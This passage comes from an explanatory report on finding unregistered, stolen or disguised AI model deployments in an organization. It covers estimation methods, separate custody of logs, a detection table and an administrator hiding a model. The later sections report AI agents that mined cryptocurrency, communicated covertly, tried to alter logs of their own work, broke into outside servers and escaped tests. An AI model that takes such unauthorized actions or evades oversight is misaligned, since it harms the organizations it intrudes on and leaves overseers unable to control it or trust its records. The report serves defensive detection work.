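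The formula can also overestimate the total. If the network scan mostly covers servers, the disk search mostly covers laptops, and only five models appear in both, it gives an absurdly high 2,160. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease counts, recommends using at least three sources, because you can't measure how much two sources depend on each other from those two alone.

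Running more searches won't find a model that none of them can recognize. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) compared nine scanners that look for passwords and keys exposed in web applications. Of 194 exposed credentials, 27 went undetected by all nine, and the researchers found those only by manual analysis.

### Checking a random sample by hand

Doerfler and colleagues make the two sources independent by using a random sample as one of them. In a study of breast cancer patients in Atlanta, they combined hospital reports of recurrences with a review of 200 randomly chosen patients' records.

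The insurer could do the same with its 2,000 machines. Suppose its scan has found unregistered models on 100 of them. Specialists then examine 200 random machines by hand, 10 of which are among the 100. Of the other 190, four have a model that the scan missed. Applying that share to all 1,900 machines that the scan cleared gives:

100 + 1,900 × 4 ÷ 190 = 140 machines

The 95% interval runs from 104, the number already found, to about 177. At an hour per machine, the check would take one person five weeks, so an organization might run it once a year.

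This estimate assumes that the specialists make no mistakes, and a good disguise might fool them too. A random sample is also a poor way to find something rare. If only four of the 2,000 machines are running a disguised model, there is about a two-in-three chance that the sample includes none of them.

### Bills and GPU-hours that nobody can explain

The GPU ledger in the earlier example ended with 24 GPU-hours that belonged to no approved job. The insurer can do the same with a model provider's bill by subtracting the cost of all registered programs' calls. The remainder measures unexplained use, not the number of models, since $500 could come from one script that makes many calls or 50 that make few.

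Gaps in the records make the remainder too large, while work hidden inside an approved job or budget makes it too small. The two figures also have to come from different sources. If the insurer takes both from the provider's dashboard, it is comparing a record with itself, and the remainder will always be close to zero.

A theft in March 2026 shows how the method can fail completely. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reports that attackers stole one of its keys for calling publicly available models and used it for three weeks. The calls were worth about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day. The model's developer had given METR free credits, so METR received no bill that could have revealed the theft, and it had no way to set a spending limit on the key. Staff were also accustomed to heavy usage and meaningless error messages. METR has since added spending alerts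 where it can. An organization with free credits should price its calls as if it were paying for them, so that sudden increases stand out.

### Which searches find which deployments

In this table, "likely" means a search should find most deployments of that kind, "if" introduces a condition for finding them, and "blind" means the search has no realistic chance of finding them.

| Search | Forgotten | Unsanctioned | Stolen | Disguised |
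|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking staff | If someone remembers it | If staff don't expect punishment | Blind: the thief hides its origin | Blind: only the person hiding it knows |
| Cloud lists and logs | Likely: the machine is still listed | If it uses a company account | If the log covers reads of weights files | If nobody can explain the machine |
| Disk search | Likely: the file is unaltered | Likely: the file is unaltered | If the team can identify the weights | If the file is readable |
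| Process search | Likely: it runs all day | If it is running during a scan | If the team can identify the model | If its memory use stands out |
| Network scan | Likely: it answers on its usual port | If the port is open to others | If the team can test its answers | Blind: it need not answer |
| Traffic records | If programs still use it | Likely: most staff use well-known services | If someone copies the weights over the network | If it contacts an unexplained address |
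| GPU-hour ledger | Likely: it holds memory without a job | If it uses a counted GPU | If it runs outside an approved job | If it runs outside an approved job |
| Training detectors | Blind: it only does inference | Blind: it mostly does inference | If someone is fine-tuning it | If it is training and the readings are genuine |
| Answer tests and fingerprints | If another search has found it | If another search has found it | If the team has the original to compare | If another search has found it |
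| Startup checks | Likely: nobody renews its approval | If it is on a company server | If reviewers check its fingerprint | If its operator can't switch them off |

No search is likely to find a disguised deployment. Several of the conditions in that column also depend on records that the person hiding the model may be able to change, especially if they are an administrator.

### An administrator with something to hide

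Suppose an administrator at the insurer has full control of a server with eight GPUs and sells access to a model on it at night. The scheduler lists the work as a simulation of flood damage.

| Record | Can the administrator change it? |
|---|---|
| File names, process names and logs on the server | Yes |
| GPU telemetry | Yes, because software on the server collects it |
| Job description in the scheduler | Yes, because the administrator wrote it |
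| Register entry | Only if owners can approve their own entries |
| Log copies in a separate account | Not after the server has sent them |
| Network flow records | Not if another team runs the network equipment |
| Supplier's bill | No |
| Power readings from outside the server | Not if someone else controls the meter |

The server's job description says it runs a flood simulation, but its flow records show thousands of short exchanges with outside addresses every night, which a flood simulation shouldn't need. The power readings rise and fall with those exchanges. Neither record identifies the model, but together they contradict the job description, which gives the security team enough reason to copy the server's memory before anyone questions the administrator. The electricity bill is little help because a real simulation might have used just as much power.

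The unusual traffic comes from the administrator's customers, so a model that the administrator used alone, from inside the building, might produce none. In that case, the team could ask an engineer to rerun the flood simulation on another machine and compare the results and the running time. If nobody can reproduce the work, the administrator has to explain what the GPUs were doing.

All this depends on separate custody, where different people control the server and the records about it. Suppose three records each have a 70% chance of exposing the administrator. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. If the administrator can edit all three, that chance may be close to zero. For the same reason, two searches that rely on one administrator's logs shouldn't count as two sources in an overlap estimate.

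The insurer should therefore send copies of its logs to an account that no server administrator can delete from, and require two people to approve any change to how long it keeps them. It also needs an alarm for servers that stop sending logs. A company with only one administrator could pay an outside firm to hold the copies.

Separate logs are useful against AI agents too. When OpenAI investigated the July incident, it found that agents had sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their own work. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors read, though a successful attempt would have been harder to observe.

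### When an AI agent acts without permission

An agent can start a program, call a model or take over computing power without anyone asking it to. In *RSIGym*, an agent called models outside its budget, and developers disclosed several more serious incidents in 2025 and 2026. In most of these, the developer knew it was running the model but didn't know what the model was doing or which systems it could reach.

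*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an agent called ROME that used some of its training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency while it was being trained on Alibaba's cloud. The training measurements didn't reveal this. The first sign was a burst of firewall alerts about traffic from the training servers. The team then matched the times of the alerts to particular training episodes. A GPU-hour ledger would probably not have shown the mining, because the GPUs were already assigned to an approved job.

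The largest incident, which OpenAI describes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), involved one of its unreleased research models. On 12 May 2026, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software store, although the agents weren't supposed to communicate. On 26 May, an agent reached the internet without permission. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of the store in early July didn't understand its significance. On 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

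Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company detected the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI tools. OpenAI was alerted on 19 July, when a security monitor flagged unusual activity by internal accounts. It connected the two investigations the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July. Hugging Face had therefore noticed the agents several days before OpenAI, which developed them, understood what they were doing.

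That disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, the company had found six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic and its contractor had believed that the test machines had no internet access. The first two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions.

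| Incident | First known activity | Alarm or review | Delay | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| ROME | Not given | Not given | Unknown | Firewall alerts |
| OpenAI | 12 May 2026 | 19 July 2026 | Nearly 10 weeks | Alert about unusual account activity |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 12 to 16 weeks | Review after OpenAI's disclosure |

OpenAI's delay is only eight days if counted from the break-in at Hugging Face. Either way, these delays probably make detection look faster than it is, because undetected incidents can't be disclosed.

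More cases followed in early August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the same day that two more models had escaped tests.

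Firewalls, account records and stored transcripts revealed these incidents, so an organization that runs agents should keep all three outside the agents' reach and have someone review them together. At OpenAI, an early warning existed for weeks but didn't reach the people who could have recognized its importance.

### From stolen weights to bought access

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, June 2026) argues that security teams worried about an AI agent getting out of control should pay more attention to bought access. These teams have often looked for stolen weights. The study draws on 14 expert interviews about detecting such agents from outside the organizations that run them.

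They argue that a model's abilities increasingly depend on how much computing it uses while answering, not just on its weights. One interviewee estimated that the most capable models need at least 8 to 16 GPUs, and some need 72 or more. An agent without that hardware has to send its requests to one of a few providers. The interviewee called watching traffic to those providers "the single most reliable detection strategy available today."

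How much an organization can see depends on where the agent runs:

- If the organization hosts the agent in its own cloud account, it can keep detailed logs, but outsiders see almost nothing.
- If the agent is part of a supplier's product, the supplier has the full records and the customer gets a filtered view.
- If the agent runs on a laptop and calls a hosted model, the network carries lookups and connections to the provider.
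- If both the agent and its model run on local hardware, there is no provider's bill and almost no trace outside the machine.

An agent that runs on purchased model access can cost too little to notice. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active one would cost about $75 a day, or $2,250 over 30 days. An alert on total cloud spending at a large company would miss that amount, but a check for calls from unregistered keys could find the agent on the first day.

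Traffic to model providers is also common now because so many ordinary programs use them. Bollinger and colleagues accept that volume alone is a weak signal. A security engineer they interviewed described years of attempts to flag unusual behavior automatically and said, "we never really succeeded at that." A company has an advantage over an outside observer because it can compare each connection with its register.

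The argument is weaker for organizations with their own accelerators. The insurer's 64 GPUs are more than enough for the smaller of those setups, so an agent or employee with access to them may not need to buy anything. Watching for bought access also wouldn't have helped much with the July incident, because the agents were using OpenAI's own unreleased model. The insurer should therefore watch for bought access on all its machines and keep the GPU ledger for its servers.

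### What developers disclose about their own instances

AI developers run many unreleased models for training, testing and internal work, and they have published more about monitoring these models than about counting them. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning in many major training runs and in a "significant majority" of its employees' use of coding agents. The tests that led to the incident had no such monitoring.

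OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For its more capable Astra models, the rule covers every use that involves tools. Such a rule still depends on an inventory, because a monitor can't cover a model instance that nobody has connected to it.

OpenAI's technical report includes an example of an incomplete inventory. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down. On 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down another version in that family that had been receiving little traffic. A search based on recent activity could easily miss such a version. According to the report, OpenAI was still developing company-wide tools to find and stop tests by the type of agent or task, which suggests that it couldn't yet do so reliably from one place.

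Anthropic's July account gives the number of test runs the company reviewed, but one loaded model can serve thousands of runs, so this figure doesn't show how many instances were running. Anthropic also promises more continuous monitoring of test transcripts. Neither that account nor OpenAI's August reports give the number of instances running inside each company, the share its register covers, or the results of any planted test. Publishing exact locations could help thieves, but publishing an overall recall figure would be much less risky.

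Of these figures, the six-day gap at OpenAI comes closest to measuring how complete a developer's inventory was. Other organizations can measure the same thing with a drill. The insurer could choose one model, order every copy stopped, and record when the team declares the job finished. A second team, with its own tools and logs, would then spend two weeks looking for copies still running.
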